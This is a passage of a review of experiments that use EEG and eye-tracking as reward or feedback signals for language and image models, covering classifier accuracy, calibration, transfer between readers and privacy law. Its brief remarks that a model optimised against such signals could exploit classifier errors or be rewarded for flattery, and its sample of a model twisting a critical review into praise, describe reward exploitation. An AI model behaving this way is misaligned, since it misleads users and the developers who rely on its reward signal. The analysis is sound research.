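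Harada and Oseki used EEG to train a language model. They took existing recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews at their own pace. An eye-tracker had shown which word each stretch of EEG belonged to. Their classifier, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, received both the text and the EEG and learned to score positive sentences above neutral and negative ones. It then labelled pairs of sentences, and they used DPO on these pairs to train GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews.

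The trained model wrote more positively than the original, and about as positively as versions trained on human ratings or on labels predicted from the text alone. The EEG contributed little to the labels. The classifier reached 79.3 per cent from text alone, 82.9 per cent with EEG, and 75.4 per cent with random noise in place of the EEG. Noise is a weak comparison because it made the classifier worse than text alone. Pairing each sentence with the EEG from a different sentence would better test whether the recordings matter.

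More importantly, the labels describe the sentiment a sentence expresses, not what its reader thinks. The readers were asked to identify the sentiment, and someone who hated a film can still see that "I love this movie" is praise. A reward based on these labels does not measure how good a text is, because a harsh review can be accurate and well written. In one sample, a review opened by asking whether we really need a 77-minute film to tell us something. The trained model completed the question, answered "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the film.

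The recordings covered every word, but the classifier gave each sentence only one score, so the method doesn't help assign credit within a sentence.

### Satisfaction with a whole answer

Park and colleagues come closest to decoding a reader's own judgement. Their 30 participants each read 50 answers from a language model, spending 12 seconds on each, and rated them from 1 to 5. Their classifier had to tell answers a reader had rated 1 from those the same reader had rated 5. In the averaged recordings, slow brain waves (1 to 4 cycles per second) were stronger from the fourth second onwards when people were very satisfied. Fast waves (33 to 49 cycles per second) were weaker in the first four seconds when they were very dissatisfied. People read many words in four seconds, so differences measured over that time can't be traced to a single word.

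The 81 per cent is probably too optimistic for ordinary use. It comes from only 796 of 1,500 possible trials, because the milder ratings were left out and some recordings may have been lost. The same people appeared in both the training and test data, as the researchers acknowledge, and so did the same 50 answers. Readers largely agreed about those answers, giving the intended good ones 4.2 on average and the intended bad ones 1.7. A classifier could therefore predict the rating without detecting satisfaction, by recognising an answer from traces of its layout in the readers' eye movements. Testing on new people and new answers would rule this out.

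Zhang and colleagues use satisfaction decoded from EEG without training the generator. If the classifier classifies the viewer as dissatisfied with an image, a second model rewrites the prompt and the generator produces a new image, up to five times. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfying images rose from 65 to 92 per cent. But the comparison was only with the first image, so we don't know how much rewriting the prompt without EEG would have helped.

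The EEG could plausibly account for much of that gain. Suppose every new image has a 65 per cent chance of satisfying the viewer, and the classifier is right 80 per cent of the time. Stopping when the classifier approves would then give a satisfying image about 88 per cent of the time. Pressing a button would work better, but the interface is meant for people who can't easily press one, such as those with motor neurone disease. The researchers calibrated the classifier on EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before healthy volunteers pressed a button, and would need another way to find the right moment in people who can't press one.

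### Noise, new readers and optimisation

Combining results from several readers reduces noise. If their classifiers make independent errors, a majority vote needs about 27 readers to raise accuracy from 62 to 90 per cent, but only three if each classifier is already 81 per cent accurate. This favours feedback on whole answers over feedback on words. But adding readers wouldn't correct a misconception they share.

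Transfer between people has worked best for visible robot errors. Kim, Shin and Lee trained each person's classifier on recordings from the other 11, and accuracy was typically 70 to 90 per cent. For text, *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* notes that current systems need a long calibration for each person, task and type of electrode. Zhang and colleagues also report limited accuracy without individual calibration. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which tries to identify the words someone is reading, uses a large data set from one person and leaves transfer between people for later work.

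Calibration also weakens the argument that EEG saves people from giving explicit feedback. To learn what approval looks like in a reader's EEG, a developer first has to ask that reader what they approve of. Calibration is worth the effort only if the classifier then works on many more answers than the reader rated.

None of these experiments tested whether the signal stays informative while a language model is optimised against it. Live EEG, like recorded gaze, should be harder to exploit than a predictor that sees only the text. The classifier in *Cognitive Feedback* has only part of this protection, because it also takes the text as input and a policy could exploit errors in how it processes that text. Even a perfect satisfaction signal would reward flattery, as a rating would.

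### Privacy

Brain activity and eye movements differ enough between people to make transfer difficult, and software can use the same differences to recognise a person. Removing names from a data set therefore doesn't make it anonymous. Recording gaze through a webcam also means filming the reader's face.

The recordings can reveal more than the feedback a developer wanted. Gaze reflects how well someone knows a language and which passages hold their interest. The classifier in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* could not detect moral disagreement, but a classifier that succeeded would expose people's political and religious views. Zhang and colleagues call for encryption, informed consent and safeguards against decoding private thoughts and feelings without permission.

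The law may limit who can take part. The European Union's AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, and it counts satisfaction as an emotion. The ban could affect companies that pay annotators to wear EEG caps. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* cites it as an unresolved obstacle.

A developer could reduce the risk by decoding the signals on the reader's device and sending only the rewards. But word-by-word rewards still reveal private information to anyone who knows the text. If a reader's rewards repeatedly drop at "acceptable" in statements about euthanasia, anyone who sees those rewards can guess the reader's view.
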